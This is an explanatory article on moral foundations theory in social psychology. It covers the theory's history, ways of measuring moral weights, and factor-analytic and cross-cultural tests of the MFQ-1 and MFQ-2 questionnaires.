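# Moral foundations theory and how moral weights are distributed across cultures

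## What the theory claims and what a moral weight is

Moral foundations theory is a social psychology theory of why moral judgements look alike across cultures in some respects and different in others. According to the theory, people everywhere judge right and wrong using a small set of basic concerns, called foundations, but cultures and individuals differ in how much each concern counts. The best-known list has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (sometimes called sanctity). The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph published the first version in 2004, and Haidt, Jesse Graham and a changing group of co-authors have revised it several times since.

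The theory describes moral judgement and does not address which judgements are correct. Researchers testing it mostly examine how many separate concerns there are and what weight people give to each. A weight is how much a concern counts in a person's moral judgement. Researchers measure it in three ways, and the choice of measure can even change which of two people appears to care more about purity.

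### One moral concern or several

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the 1960s, thought that morality was based on justice alone. He believed that children everywhere come to understand justice by learning to take other people's points of view, and that a high regard for loyalty or obedience is a stage in that development. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) describes how later psychologists broadened this account. Carol Gilligan added an ethic of care. Elliot Turiel defined morality in terms of justice, rights and welfare, and classed many other social rules as conventions. On Turiel's view, a child will say that hitting someone is wrong anywhere, but that coming to school without a uniform is wrong only if the school requires one.

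Many societies have strict rules that fit badly into this scheme. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Brahmins in India who think it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the populations most psychology has studied.) In a study published in 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues asked people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar and North Americans about rules on food, clothing and sex roles. All the Indian groups treated the rules as universal obligations, while the Americans thought some were conventions.

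Shweder went on to propose that people talk about morality in three "ethics", which cultures develop to different degrees:

- The ethic of autonomy protects individuals, and its terms are harm, rights and justice.
- The ethic of community protects institutions and social order. It treats a person as the holder of a role, with duties of respect, loyalty and obedience.
- The ethic of divinity protects a sacred element in each person from degradation, and its terms are purity, sanctity and sin.

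Turiel and two colleagues objected to the Bhubaneswar study. In one of its stories, a widow eats fish. Americans see the rule against this as only an arbitrary local one, but people in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a widow's sexual appetite, that she will act on it, and that this will offend her dead husband's spirit. If so, the Indians and the Americans may share a morality of harm and disagree only about the facts. The objection is a good one, and it applies to any comparison in which the researcher decides what an act means.

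### Harmless offences in Brazil and Philadelphia

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias wrote stories about acts that offend but hurt nobody. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In a third, a son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave. They told these and similar stories to 360 people in Recife, a poor city in north-eastern Brazil, in Porto Alegre, in the richer south, and in Philadelphia. In each city they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children of high socioeconomic status, and the same numbers of each of low status. The high-status adults were university students. The low-status adults included night-school pupils in Recife, maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, and passers-by outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia.

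After each story the interviewer asked, among other things, whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the respondent, whether someone should stop or punish the actor, and whether the act would still be wrong in a country where people did it often. A person who answered yes to the last question was treating the act as a moral violation rather than a breach of convention. The table gives the average percentage of stories that each group judged universally wrong.

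| City | Adults, low status | Adults, high status | Children, low status | Children, high status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70 | 26 | 93 | 82 |
| Porto Alegre | 64 | 29 | 86 | 58 |
| Philadelphia | 63 | 14 | 72 | 25 |

Adults named a victim other than the actor in only 13% of cases. When the researchers dropped every answer in which the respondent saw some harm or felt no offence, the gap between the social classes remained, so differences in reported beliefs about harm do not explain it. Supporters of dyadic morality, a rival theory on which all moral judgement rests on perceived harm, can reply that someone may sense harm without naming a victim. Haidt and colleagues had the opposite worry, that people condemn an act first and find a victim afterwards. For example, one child who struggled to say why the woman with the flag had done wrong suggested that the flag might clog the drain.

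Philadelphia students had more in common with Brazilian students than with poorer Philadelphians, so a researcher who had compared only students would have concluded that morality hardly varies.

### From four intuitions to six foundations

In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) looked for a common source of such different moralities. From five works (two on human universals, two on cultural differences and one on chimpanzees and other primates), they listed the kinds of social event that people or apes react to as good or bad. Three kinds appeared in all five works: suffering, cheating or reciprocity, and behaviour that does or does not fit someone's rank. They added purity because of research on disgust and the many religious laws about food, sex and corpses, so the first version of the theory had four items. Loyalty to one's own group appears only in an endnote, as the best candidate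 for a fifth, although later papers usually credit the 2004 article with all five.

Haidt and Joseph compared these intuitions to the receptors on the tongue. The same few kinds of receptor serve every cuisine, but they don't determine what any cuisine will be. Similarly, Haidt and Joseph thought that evolution has prepared the mind to feel flashes of approval or disapproval at certain patterns of events, and that each culture builds its own virtues from these flashes. The table lists the five foundations, the problem that each one helped human ancestors solve, according to Graham and colleagues, and some example violations.

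| Foundation | Ancestral problem | An everyday violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | A boy mocks a classmate until she cries |
| Fairness | Gaining from partnerships | A flatmate eats the shared food and never shops |
| Loyalty | Holding a coalition together | A player gives the team's tactics to a rival |
| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | A pupil shouts at a teacher |
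| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | A diner gorges, vomits on purpose and goes back for more |

Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and call loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations, because they hold groups together.

A tally of five books and articles is a thin basis for a list of this kind, and critics said that the choice was arbitrary. The later part of *Moral Foundations Theory* answers them with five criteria for what counts as a foundation:

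1. People condemn others over it even when the act does not touch them, for instance in gossip.
2. Violations set off fast, emotional reactions.
3. The concern is widespread among cultures, though not necessarily universal.
4. There are signs of innate preparation for it, in other primates or in very young children.
5. An existing evolutionary theory explains how it benefited those who had it.

A candidate must also differ from the foundations already on the list. Fairness does well on most of these criteria, although the evidence for a sense of fairness in other primates was disputed. Purity does worse. In 2013 the theory's proponents knew of no evidence for it in other primates or in infants. They also had no evidence for authority in infants, so two of the original five foundations were on the list without complete evidence.

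The list of foundations has never been final. In 2007 the researchers offered $1,000 to anyone who could establish a new foundation or show that an existing one should be dropped. Nobody won the full sum, but the researchers paid $500 each for three suggestions: liberty (resentment of people who dominate others), efficiency (anger at waste when a group shares a goal) and ownership. Haidt proposed liberty as a sixth foundation in 2012, and honesty is another candidate. In 2013 the researchers decided that equality was not a distinct foundation, because they took equal shares to be a special case of fairness in which everybody has contributed the same amount.

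Ten years later Atari and colleagues, again including Haidt and Graham, reversed that decision. They split fairness into equality, meaning equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, meaning rewards and punishments that match what each person has contributed or done. A person can want both. With care, loyalty, authority and purity, this makes six foundations, not including liberty. The case for the split rests largely on questionnaire data. The five criteria were the same in both years, so they evidently leave much to judgement, especially how different two concerns must be to count as two.

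### Five claims that can fail separately

Graham and colleagues sum up the theory in four claims: the mind comes with a moral "first draft", culture edits it, quick intuitions come before reasoning, and there are many foundations because our ancestors faced many recurrent problems. They write that the theory would have to be abandoned if any one of these proved false. When discussing weights, it helps to divide the theory instead into claims about how many moral concerns there are, where they occur, where they come from and how much they count, because evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

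Moral foundations theorists hold most firmly that there are several moral concerns, which supporters of a purely harm-based morality deny. They are much less committed to the claim that there are only a few. They allow that there may be 74 foundations, or 122, or 27, or five, "but certainly more than one". They compare the task to counting planets. Countless bodies orbit the sun, and astronomers reserve the word "planet" for the ones that matter most. If there turned out to be 27 foundations, pluralism would survive, but the theory would lose its practical attraction, which is that five or six numbers capture most of what you want to know about someone's moral outlook.

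The theory claims that the foundations occur everywhere, but it allows that a culture can suppress one. Nazi Germany did this when it treated compassion as softness, and many hunter-gatherer bands do it when they stop any one man from dominating the rest. One society without a visible concern for authority therefore does not refute the theory. To refute it, a foundation would have to be missing from a large share of societies, and the theory sets no threshold for that share.

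Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean organized in advance of experience, and they illustrate it with an experiment on rhesus monkeys. Young monkeys that had never feared snakes became afraid of a toy snake after one viewing of a film in which an adult monkey recoiled from it. A similar film with flowers did not make them afraid of flowers. The monkeys had to learn their fear of snakes, but they were predisposed to learn it. Psychologists still dispute whether anything similar is true of loyalty or purity. Showing that these concerns are universal would not settle the dispute, as Graham and colleagues point out, because every society has also invented ways to carry water, and nobody thinks those are innate.

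The last claim is that weights vary, and it could be true even if all the others were false. Even if children learned their whole morality from their parents, they would still grow up to differ in how much they cared about obedience. So if one nation scores higher than another on authority in a survey, that supports the claim about weights but has almost no bearing on the claim about innateness.

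### Three measures of a weight

Haidt and Joseph listed several ways in which cultures differ, but only one, a culture's "relative use" of each intuition, is a difference of weight. Cultures also differ in what triggers an intuition and in what particular virtues mean. Honour can mean integrity in one place and chastity in another. Two peoples might care equally about purity and still condemn different acts. Any measure of weight has to separate it from these other differences, and existing measures do so with varying success.

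The simplest measure of moral weight is the endorsement score. Researchers give people a questionnaire, usually a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with several items for each foundation, and average each person's answers by foundation. One purity item reads, "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." The score's weakness is that some people agree with nearly everything or tend to choose the top of a scale, so they score high on every foundation.

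A relative score corrects for this by subtracting a person's average over all the foundations from their endorsement score for each one, or a nation's average from each of its scores. It shows which concerns stand out in a profile. But a person's relative scores always add up to zero, so nobody can score high on everything, and someone who takes all of morality more seriously than other people looks the same as someone who merely chooses higher ratings.

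The judgement coefficient comes from verdicts on particular cases instead of statements of principle. It rests on a simple model in which the wrongness of an act is a weighted sum of its violations:

*W* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₅*x*₅ + *e*

*W* is a person's rating of how wrong the act is. Each *x* records how far the act violates one foundation, say 0 for not at all and 1 for clearly. *a* is the rating the person gives to an act that violates no foundation, and *e* is the part of the rating that the model doesn't explain. The *b*s are the judgement coefficients. With ratings of enough different cases, a researcher can estimate the person's coefficient for purity, which is how far *W* rises when a purity violation is present and everything else stays the same.

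Two imaginary people, Ana and Ben, answer a questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5 and then rate some acts from 0 (fine) to 10 (very wrong).

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 3 |
| Average of the five | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Purity: endorsement score | 4 | 3 |
| Purity: relative score | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Rating of an act that violates nothing | 0 | 2 |
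| Rating of an act that violates only purity | 4 | 6 |
| Purity: judgement coefficient | 4 | 4 |

Whether Ana or Ben gives purity more weight depends on the measure. Ana has the higher endorsement score, Ben has the higher relative score, and their judgement coefficients are equal because the violation adds four points to each person's rating. Ben rates the impure act as worse than Ana does, but he is harsher about everything. All three answers are correct because each measure captures something different. The endorsement score shows how strongly someone agrees with statements about purity, the relative score shows how purity ranks among that person's own concerns, and the judgement coefficient shows how much an act's impurity changes the verdict.

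Judgement coefficients also have problems. The model assumes that violations add up, which may be false and must fail near the top of the scale, where there is no room for a worse rating. People who avoid the ends of a scale get small coefficients for that reason alone. The coefficients also depend on how the researcher codes each violation (the *x*s). If the researcher marks the widow's fish as a breach of purity that harms nobody, but the respondent condemns her for hurting her husband's spirit, a concern with harm ends up in the coefficient for purity. This is Turiel's objection in the form of a coding problem. Supporters of dyadic morality could express their whole position in the same terms, by claiming that the other coefficients should shrink to nothing once harm is recorded as the respondent perceives it.

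Haidt and colleagues did something close to this in 1993. They checked how often people's answers about harm and about offence each matched their verdicts on whether an act was universally wrong. In the four mostly permissive groups, all of them high-status, harm matched the verdict in 66% of cases and offence in 55%. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, harm matched in 56% and offence in 70%. The twelfth group had no clear majority. Matching rates are not coefficients, and they cannot show whether perceived harm caused the condemnation or resulted from it. But they suggest that the groups differed in what influenced their verdicts as well as in how severe the verdicts were.

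### Variation between and within groups

Whichever measure a researcher uses, scores vary both between nations, because national averages differ, and within nations, because people differ from their own nation's average. The between-nation share is the fraction of the total variation that lies between nations. It would be zero if every nation had the same average and one if everyone within each nation had the same score.

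National averages can mislead on their own because they don't show how much people within each nation differ. Suppose two nations of equal size average 3.0 and 3.4 on purity, and people in each typically score about 0.8 above or below their own nation's average (a standard deviation of 0.8). The difference between the nations then accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring nation would score above a random person from the other only about 64% of the time. Knowing which nation values purity more on average is therefore little help in guessing a stranger's views.

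In the percentages from Brazil and Philadelphia, whether judgments differ more by social class or by city depends on whether the sample is adults or children. On his homepage, Haidt sums up the study by saying that variation within nations, by social class, was much greater than variation between them. This is right for the adults, since Recife and Philadelphia differ by about 10 points in the share of stories judged universally wrong, averaged over both classes, while the classes within a city differ by 35 to 49. It is wrong for the children, since Recife's exceed Philadelphia's by 39 points on average and the class gap averages 29. These figures also leave out most of the variation within nations, because they compare class averages and members of the same class differ among themselves.

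The between-nation share also depends on the measure. If people in one country tend to agree with whatever statement they read, their endorsement scores will be higher than other countries' on every foundation, and the gap will look like a moral difference. Relative scores remove this gap, but they also remove any real difference in how seriously people in different countries take morality overall.

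## Questionnaires: how many moral dimensions the answers show

A separate endorsement score for loyalty makes sense only if people's answers about loyalty share something that their answers about authority lack. Psychologists test this by checking whether people who agree with one loyalty item also tend to agree with the others, and agree less consistently with items on other foundations. Nearly all of this research uses one of two questionnaires.

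### MFQ-1 and MFQ-2

Graham, Haidt and four co-authors published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-1) in 2011. It has six items for each of the five foundations, in two formats. For the 15 relevance items, people rate how much a consideration matters when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). For the 15 judgment items, they rate how far they agree with a moral statement, also from 0 to 5. Researchers use two extra items to identify people who aren't reading the questions. One is about whether someone was good at maths, and researchers discard the answers of anyone who rates this highly relevant to right and wrong.

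MFQ-2 is the 2023 successor to the original MFQ. Atari and colleagues wrote 116 candidate items and cut them to 50 in three rounds, using answers from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They also used data from 19 more nations in choosing the final 36, which cover six foundations because they had split fairness into equality and proportionality. They dropped the relevance format, which had made the scores less consistent and had confused some researchers. Instead, people rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The table gives one item per foundation from each questionnaire.

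| Foundation | MFQ-1 | MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "Whether or not someone was cruel" (relevance) | "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue" |
| Fairness, later equality | "Whether or not some people were treated differently than others" (relevance) | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income" |
| Proportionality | (no separate scale) | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money" |
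| Loyalty | "I am proud of my country's history" (judgment) | "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country" |
| Authority | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" (judgment) | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue" |
| Purity | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" (judgment) | "I believe chastity is an important virtue" |

In the United States, the MFQ-1 fairness score was more closely related to views on equal incomes than to views on hard work. Early in the development of MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues gave 494 Americans both the new items and MFQ-1. The MFQ-1 fairness score correlated at .34 with agreement with the item on equal incomes and at zero with agreement with the item on hard work. Among 346 Indians, the correlations were .11 and .12, so the score was only weakly related to either item.

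### How factor analysis counts dimensions

Factor analysis treats each answer as partly the product of a foundation that nobody can observe directly:

*answer* = *intercept* + *loading* × *foundation* + *error*

The foundation is a person's standing on, for example, purity, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The intercept is the average person's answer. The loading is how much the answer rises when purity rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, including misreading and concerns specific to one item.

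Researchers observe only the answers, so they estimate the loadings from the correlations between items. If two standardized items have nothing in common except one foundation, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. Two MFQ-2 purity items, on chastity and on virginity before marriage, have loadings of .84 and .79, so purity accounts for a correlation of .84 × .79, or about .66, between them. Two others, one comparing the body to a temple and one recommending natural medicines, have loadings of .21 and .25, so purity accounts for a correlation of only about .05. The purity score still averages all four items with two others.

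The expected correlation between two items on different foundations is the product of the items' loadings and the correlation between the foundations, which helps to settle how many dimensions there are. Care and fairness are clearly distinct if they correlate at .5, but if the estimate is close to 1, people high on care are nearly always high on fairness too, and one factor would describe the answers about as well as two.

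An exploratory analysis lets every item load on every factor. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor and sets all other loadings to zero, which is a much harder test. Either way, the researcher compares the correlations implied by the model with the observed ones. Two indices of fit are especially common. The RMSEA measures how poorly the model fits, adjusted for its complexity, and should be .06 or lower. The CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which no items are related, and should be at least .95, although some researchers accept .90.

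Comparisons between nations need more than a good fit, because the numbers in the equation may differ from one nation to another. Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Psychologists distinguish three levels of it:

- **Configural invariance:** the same items belong to the same factors in every group. Researchers may then say that the answers have the same structure everywhere.
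- **Metric invariance:** the loadings are equal as well. Researchers may then compare how strongly a foundation goes with other things, such as religiosity.
- **Scalar invariance:** the intercepts are equal too. Researchers may then compare averages.

To see why intercepts matter, suppose people in two countries care equally about purity, but herbal remedies are popular in one for unrelated reasons, so answers to the item on natural medicines are 0.6 points higher there. Since the scale has six items, that country's purity score is 0.1 points higher, and a researcher who compares the averages will report a moral difference that doesn't exist.

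### Five factors fit MFQ-1 best, but not well

Graham, Haidt and their co-authors tested MFQ-1 in 2011 on 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries, who had filled it in online. Five correlated factors fitted the answers better than one or two. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) point out that although the RMSEA was good, at .046, the CFI was only .824, which is poor by the usual standard of .95. They list 19 results from this and later work, in which the CFI ranges from .66 among American students to .94.

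A reasonable model can get a low CFI when a questionnaire's items correlate weakly, because even a model without factors then fits fairly well, which leaves little room for improvement. Some defenders of MFQ-1 therefore give more weight to its RMSEA. But a low CFI can also mean that the answers contain patterns that the five foundations do not explain, and Zakharin and Bates looked for such patterns.

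They started with 2,039 people in the United Kingdom and added one feature to the model at a time, setting aside half the sample to check that the improvements were real. They then tried the same sequence of models on four other datasets. The table shows the CFI at each step for three of these: visitors to the website of the theory's proponents, American online workers, and students at two Chinese universities.

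| Model | Website visitors (7,130) | US online workers (1,052) | Chinese students (452) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors (individualizing, binding) | .750 | .746 | .585 |
| Five factors | .813 | .816 | .607 |
| Adding factors for question format | .877 | .875 | .794 |
| Adding individualizing and binding factors | .913 | .910 | .835 |
| Adding two more foundations | .931 | .929 | .871 |
| Adding a left–right factor | .955 | .952 | .911 |
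| Adding a factor for high ratings in general | .971 | .964 | .932 |

The two additional foundations came from splitting loyalty and purity, two of the binding foundations, while care and fairness stayed as they were. Loyalty divided into loyalty to country and loyalty to "clan", meaning family and community. Purity divided into a concern with disgusting or unnatural acts and a religious "sanctity", with items about God's approval, chastity and the different roles of men and women.

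Zakharin and Bates present the result as a model with seven foundations, but allowing for question format improved the fit most. In the two mainly Western samples, it raised the CFI about as much as going from two foundations to five. In China it raised the CFI by .187, while going from two foundations to five raised it by only .022. The extra two foundations added .02 to .04. People evidently answer relevance items differently from judgment items, whichever foundation an item belongs to. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) found the same in five samples totalling 464,229 people. A model of MFQ-1 fitted far better once it accounted for the two kinds of item.

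The final model also has 232 free parameters for 30 items, so it ought to fit well. It still fit well in the half of the British sample that Zakharin and Bates had set aside, so they were not just fitting noise. But sanctity and loyalty to country are each measured by only three items, and in China the CFI was still below .95.

### Two cross-cultural tests that disagree

Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier gave a 20-item version of MFQ-1 to 8,055 students in 27 countries. They divided the countries into three sets of nine to revise the model on one set and test the revision on the next. In the first set, the five-factor model failed in every country, with at least one estimated correlation between two foundations above 1. This is impossible for a real correlation and usually means that a model has more factors than the answers can support. Iurino and Saucier then grouped the items by how they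 went together in the pooled answers. Only 10 of the 20 items belonged most strongly to their intended foundation, and only one of the five new factors drew substantially on both relevance and judgment items. The revised model could be estimated in six of the next nine countries, but in only two of the last nine (Brazil and Singapore).

In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) tested the model in 30 societies and concluded that its five-factor structure holds in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. The comparative fit index (CFI) was .94 in each group.

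The two teams used different items. According to Zakharin and Bates, the data of Doğruyol and colleagues contained only the 15 relevance items. This avoids the clash of formats that caused much of the trouble elsewhere, but it makes the test short, with only three items for each of the five foundations. On the website for his book The Righteous Mind, Haidt writes that he and his co-authors do not endorse any version of the questionnaire with fewer than 20 items.

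Iurino and Saucier required the model to work in each country separately, with a few hundred students in each, while Doğruyol and colleagues compared two large blocs of 4,971 and 1,997 people. Atari and colleagues object to dividing countries into two blocs because countries differ from the WEIRD pattern by degrees. Pooling countries gives more stable estimates but can hide a country in which the model fails.

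Other details of the study may have weakened the evidence for the five factors in the 27 countries. Every student saw the items in the same order, which can inflate correlations between neighbouring items. But the same students' answers to questionnaires on personality and general beliefs caused far fewer problems, so the sample itself was probably not the cause.

The two conclusions are closer than they seem, because neither test supports ranking nations by their MFQ-1 scores. Doğruyol and colleagues found configural but not metric invariance. The items' loadings differ between WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, which leaves no basis for comparing averages. Even comparisons within one country can fail. Zakharin and Bates cite an American study in which scores for Black and White respondents lacked scalar invariance. When Atari, Graham and Dehghani compared Iran with the United States, invariance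 failed at all three levels, and they had trouble translating some items, including one about acts being wrong because they are "unnatural".

### MFQ-2 in 19 nations

Atari and colleagues designed MFQ-2 to avoid these problems. In May 2021 they tested it on 3,902 people in 19 nations, including Argentina and the United Arab Emirates. Each nation supplied about 205 people, chosen to match its population on characteristics such as age and gender. None of these nations had taken part in the earlier rounds.

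Six factors fitted the pooled answers very well in an analysis that allowed every item to load on every factor, with a CFI of .979 and an RMSEA of .024. The stricter confirmatory model, run across the nations together, gave a CFI of .896 and an RMSEA of .052. Atari and colleagues call this strong evidence that the same six-factor structure holds in every sample. The fit is clearly better than MFQ-1's, but a CFI of .896 is below the .95 that critics of MFQ-1 had demanded, and even slightly below .90. The fit may also be overstated, because the researchers used these same answers to discard 14 of the 50 remaining items for loading on more than one factor, so an independent sample gives a fairer test.

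To find out whether nations' averages are comparable, the researchers used measurement alignment, a statistical method for groups in which invariance holds only roughly. The method starts by letting each of the 19 nations have its own loadings and intercepts. It then searches for the national averages and spreads that leave most loadings and intercepts nearly equal across nations and concentrate the remaining differences in a few. The researchers then count how many still differ. By a common rule of thumb, up to 25% is acceptable.

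The loadings were almost all equivalent. The intercepts, on which comparisons of averages depend, were less so. The table shows the share that differed, next to the loadings of each foundation's six items in the exploratory analysis. (Psychologists usually want a loading of at least .30.)

| Foundation | Lowest and highest loading | Items below .30 | Intercepts that differ between nations |
|---|---|---|---|
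| Care | .64, .74 | 0 | 5.3% |
| Equality | .38, .88 | 0 | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | .27, .72 | 2 | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | .10, .83 | 2 | 24.6% |
| Authority | .32, .59 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Purity | .21, .84 | 3 | 39.5% |

Purity fails the 25% rule, since 45 of its 114 intercepts (six items in 19 nations) differ. Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing nations on purity and trace the problem mostly to Argentina and Chile, but those two countries account for only 10 of the 45. The item that compares the body to a temple also accounts for 10, some of which may be the same ones. Loyalty passes narrowly, with 28 of its 114 intercepts differing, and one more would have put it over the limit. Many small differences need not add up to a large one, however, and purity's intercepts scored .989 on an index of invariance that runs from 0 to 1.

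Psychologists also disagree about whether comparing averages requires scalar invariance. Some hold that such comparisons are meaningless without it, while others think that requiring it means discarding good findings, and that the ways a questionnaire fails to transfer are themselves worth studying.

The individual loadings show what each score measures. The three strongest loyalty items are all about loyalty to one's country, while an item about loyalty within a sports team loads only .10 on loyalty and .36 on authority. A high loyalty score therefore mainly reflects patriotism, and someone devoted to their family but indifferent to their country could score low. The three strongest equality items are all about money, and the strongest purity items are about chastity and virginity. The temple item loads more on authority (.37) than on purity (.21), so it may reflect respect for tradition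 more than any feeling about contamination.

MFQ-2 scores are more internally consistent than MFQ-1 scores. Internal consistency measures how closely answers to a scale's items correlate, and .70 is the usual minimum. MFQ-1 often falls below that. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, for example, reports .61 for care and .56 for fairness in Polish data. For MFQ-2, the averages across the 19 nations range from .82 for purity to .90 for care, though these come from a slightly different index that tends to give higher values. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) also reports adequate reliability in four Spanish studies.

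### Equality and proportionality

The case for six foundations instead of five depends on whether equality and proportionality are distinct. Across the 19 nations, the correlation between people's scores on the two averages .21, so one score accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The correlation would be strongly positive if both measured the same idea of fairness, and strongly negative if they were opposite ends of one scale. It ranges from −.04 in Belgium, where the two are unrelated, to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. A general tendency to choose high ratings would raise all these correlations, so the true link may be weaker.

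The two concerns seem to be more independent in WEIRD nations, but the evidence for this trend is weak because the estimated correlation of .40 has a standard error of .32.

Political views support separating equality from proportionality. When Atari and colleagues used all six scores to predict where people placed themselves between left and right, higher equality scores predicted a position further left and higher proportionality scores one further right. A single fairness score would combine the two, so these opposite associations would partly cancel out. This is a good reason to measure both, but it does not show that both are foundations in the theory's sense, because a questionnaire for adults does not test whether they are innate or how they evolved.

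### Do care and fairness form one group and the rest another?

Moral foundations theorists often summarize a person's outlook with two scores, one for the individualizing foundations (care and fairness) and one for the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity). This makes sense if the foundations within each group correlate more strongly with each other than with those in the other group. Atari and colleagues tested whether they do with a network analysis, which takes the foundation scores as given and looks for groups among them.

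The network has one node for each foundation. The link between two nodes is an estimate of how closely their scores are related among people with the same scores on all the other foundations. A statistical penalty sets very weak links to zero. An algorithm then takes short random walks along the links, following strong links more often. These walks tend to stay among closely connected nodes, so the algorithm groups the nodes they visit together into a cluster.

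MFQ-1 answers from 262,629 Americans form the two expected clusters, with almost no links between them. One contains care and fairness, and the other contains the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. The MFQ-2 splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Answers to it from 515 Americans form similar clusters, with equality joining care and proportionality joining the binding foundations.

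Elsewhere the division mostly disappears. All six foundations form a single cluster in 16 of the 19 nations, and two clusters in Ireland, New Zealand and Peru. (Atari and colleagues report four two-cluster samples but name only these three, and only three makes the total 19.) Ireland and New Zealand follow the American pattern. In Peru, equality and purity form one cluster, and care is grouped with the remaining foundations, which the theory gives no reason to expect. Authority has the strongest links to the other foundations in 14 nations, which would be odd if it belonged to a separate binding group.

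This is fairly strong evidence against using the two group scores everywhere, but about 205 people is a small sample for estimating a network, and the Peruvian result in particular could be chance. The American samples were larger, although the difference between 515 and 205 people is too small to explain the contrast by itself. A bigger worry is that people who give high ratings to everything create links between all the foundations. If such people are more common in some countries, those countries will tend to have a single cluster even if their moral concerns are organized as they are in the United States.

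### Later tests of MFQ-2

Zakharin and Bates tested MFQ-2 in the United States and the United Kingdom in 2023. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025), a study of trainee teachers in Ghana, reports that their results support the six foundations, except that loyalty again splits, this time into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a nation. This is not surprising, because the items on teams and communities were already weak in the 19 nations. Loyalty has now split this way in two questionnaires, which suggests that the cause is more than one or two awkward items. Modelling the British and American answers also required individualizing and binding factors, as expected from the network results in English-speaking nations.

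The Ghanaian study surveyed 1,049 students at the University of Education in Winneba, who filled in the English version on paper in 2022. Half of them were Akan, the country's largest ethnic group, and about four in five were Christian. A six-factor model fitted well, with a CFI of .980 and an RMSEA of .043. The study used a method for ordered response categories that tends to give higher CFI values, so its CFI is not directly comparable with the .896 from the 19 nations.

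The researchers then placed two broader factors above the six, one for care and equality and one for the other four. The fit hardly changed, but the estimated correlation between the broader factors was .97, so they were in effect one general factor. Five of the six foundations, including care, loyalty and authority, were very strongly related to these broader factors, with loadings above .90. Equality's loading was only .41, so if any foundation was distinct from the rest in this sample, it was equality.

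Purity was again the weakest scale, with an internal consistency of .58. Men's and women's answers met even the strictest standard of invariance, so their scores can safely be compared. Invariance is easier to achieve among students at one university than across 19 nations and several languages. These students also rated themselves as very religious (8.1 out of 10 on average) and agreed strongly with most statements about loyalty and authority. When nearly everyone agrees with both sets of statements, it is hard to tell the two concerns apart.

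Answers from 1,099 people in Türkiye show much the same thing. Six factors fitted them very well, but individualizing and binding factors were again almost impossible to distinguish, and one overall factor summed up the six just as well. An algorithm that sorted the respondents into types produced one type with high scores on all six foundations and one with low scores on all six, rather than one devoted to individuals and another to groups. These data cannot show whether the first type is more moral or merely more agreeable.

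### How the choice of items decides the number

The choice of questionnaire items determines much of which factors appear, because a factor can appear only if there are items for it. A researcher who adds four items about animals will probably find an animal factor, because answers to those items will correlate more strongly with one another than with answers to the other items.

The first pool of 116 items for MFQ-2 included statements about giving people resources according to their needs and about equal opportunities, as Atari and colleagues record in their supplement. None of these are among the final 36. The final equality items are mostly about equal incomes, and the proportionality items are mostly about rewarding hard work. These ideas are narrow and clearly different, so it is not surprising that they form separate factors. More items on opportunity, which people of many political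 views accept, might have made the two look more closely related, and more items on need might have produced a third kind of fairness.

In the second round, Atari and colleagues ran parallel analyses, which compare the factors in real answers with those that arise by chance in random data of the same size. These suggested five, six or seven factors, depending on the settings. The researchers specified six, the number of foundations in their revised theory.

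The Turkish respondents also completed a questionnaire based on morality as cooperation, a rival theory with seven moral domains, each tied to a type of cooperation. This questionnaire has scales for family, heroism and property, which MFQ-2 lacks, but none for care or purity. A seven-factor model fitted those answers with a CFI of .997, and a six-factor model fitted the answers to MFQ-2 with a CFI of .990. So the same people appear to have six or seven moral dimensions, depending on which theorists wrote the items. A good fit shows that a questionnaire separates the concerns its authors had in mind, but not that they covered every moral concern or that another division would have fitted worse.

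The number of dimensions also depends on whether the analysis uses single items or whole foundations. For single items, a one-factor model fitted badly in Türkiye and did worse than a five-factor model in the original test of MFQ-1. This supports the theory's claim that there are several moral concerns, at least as people describe their own views, although someone who thinks they all come down to harm could still ask why people hold those views. For whole foundations, a single cluster is often enough to describe the answers outside a few mostly English-speaking nations. Both results can hold because foundations can be distinct but correlated, like school marks in physics and history.

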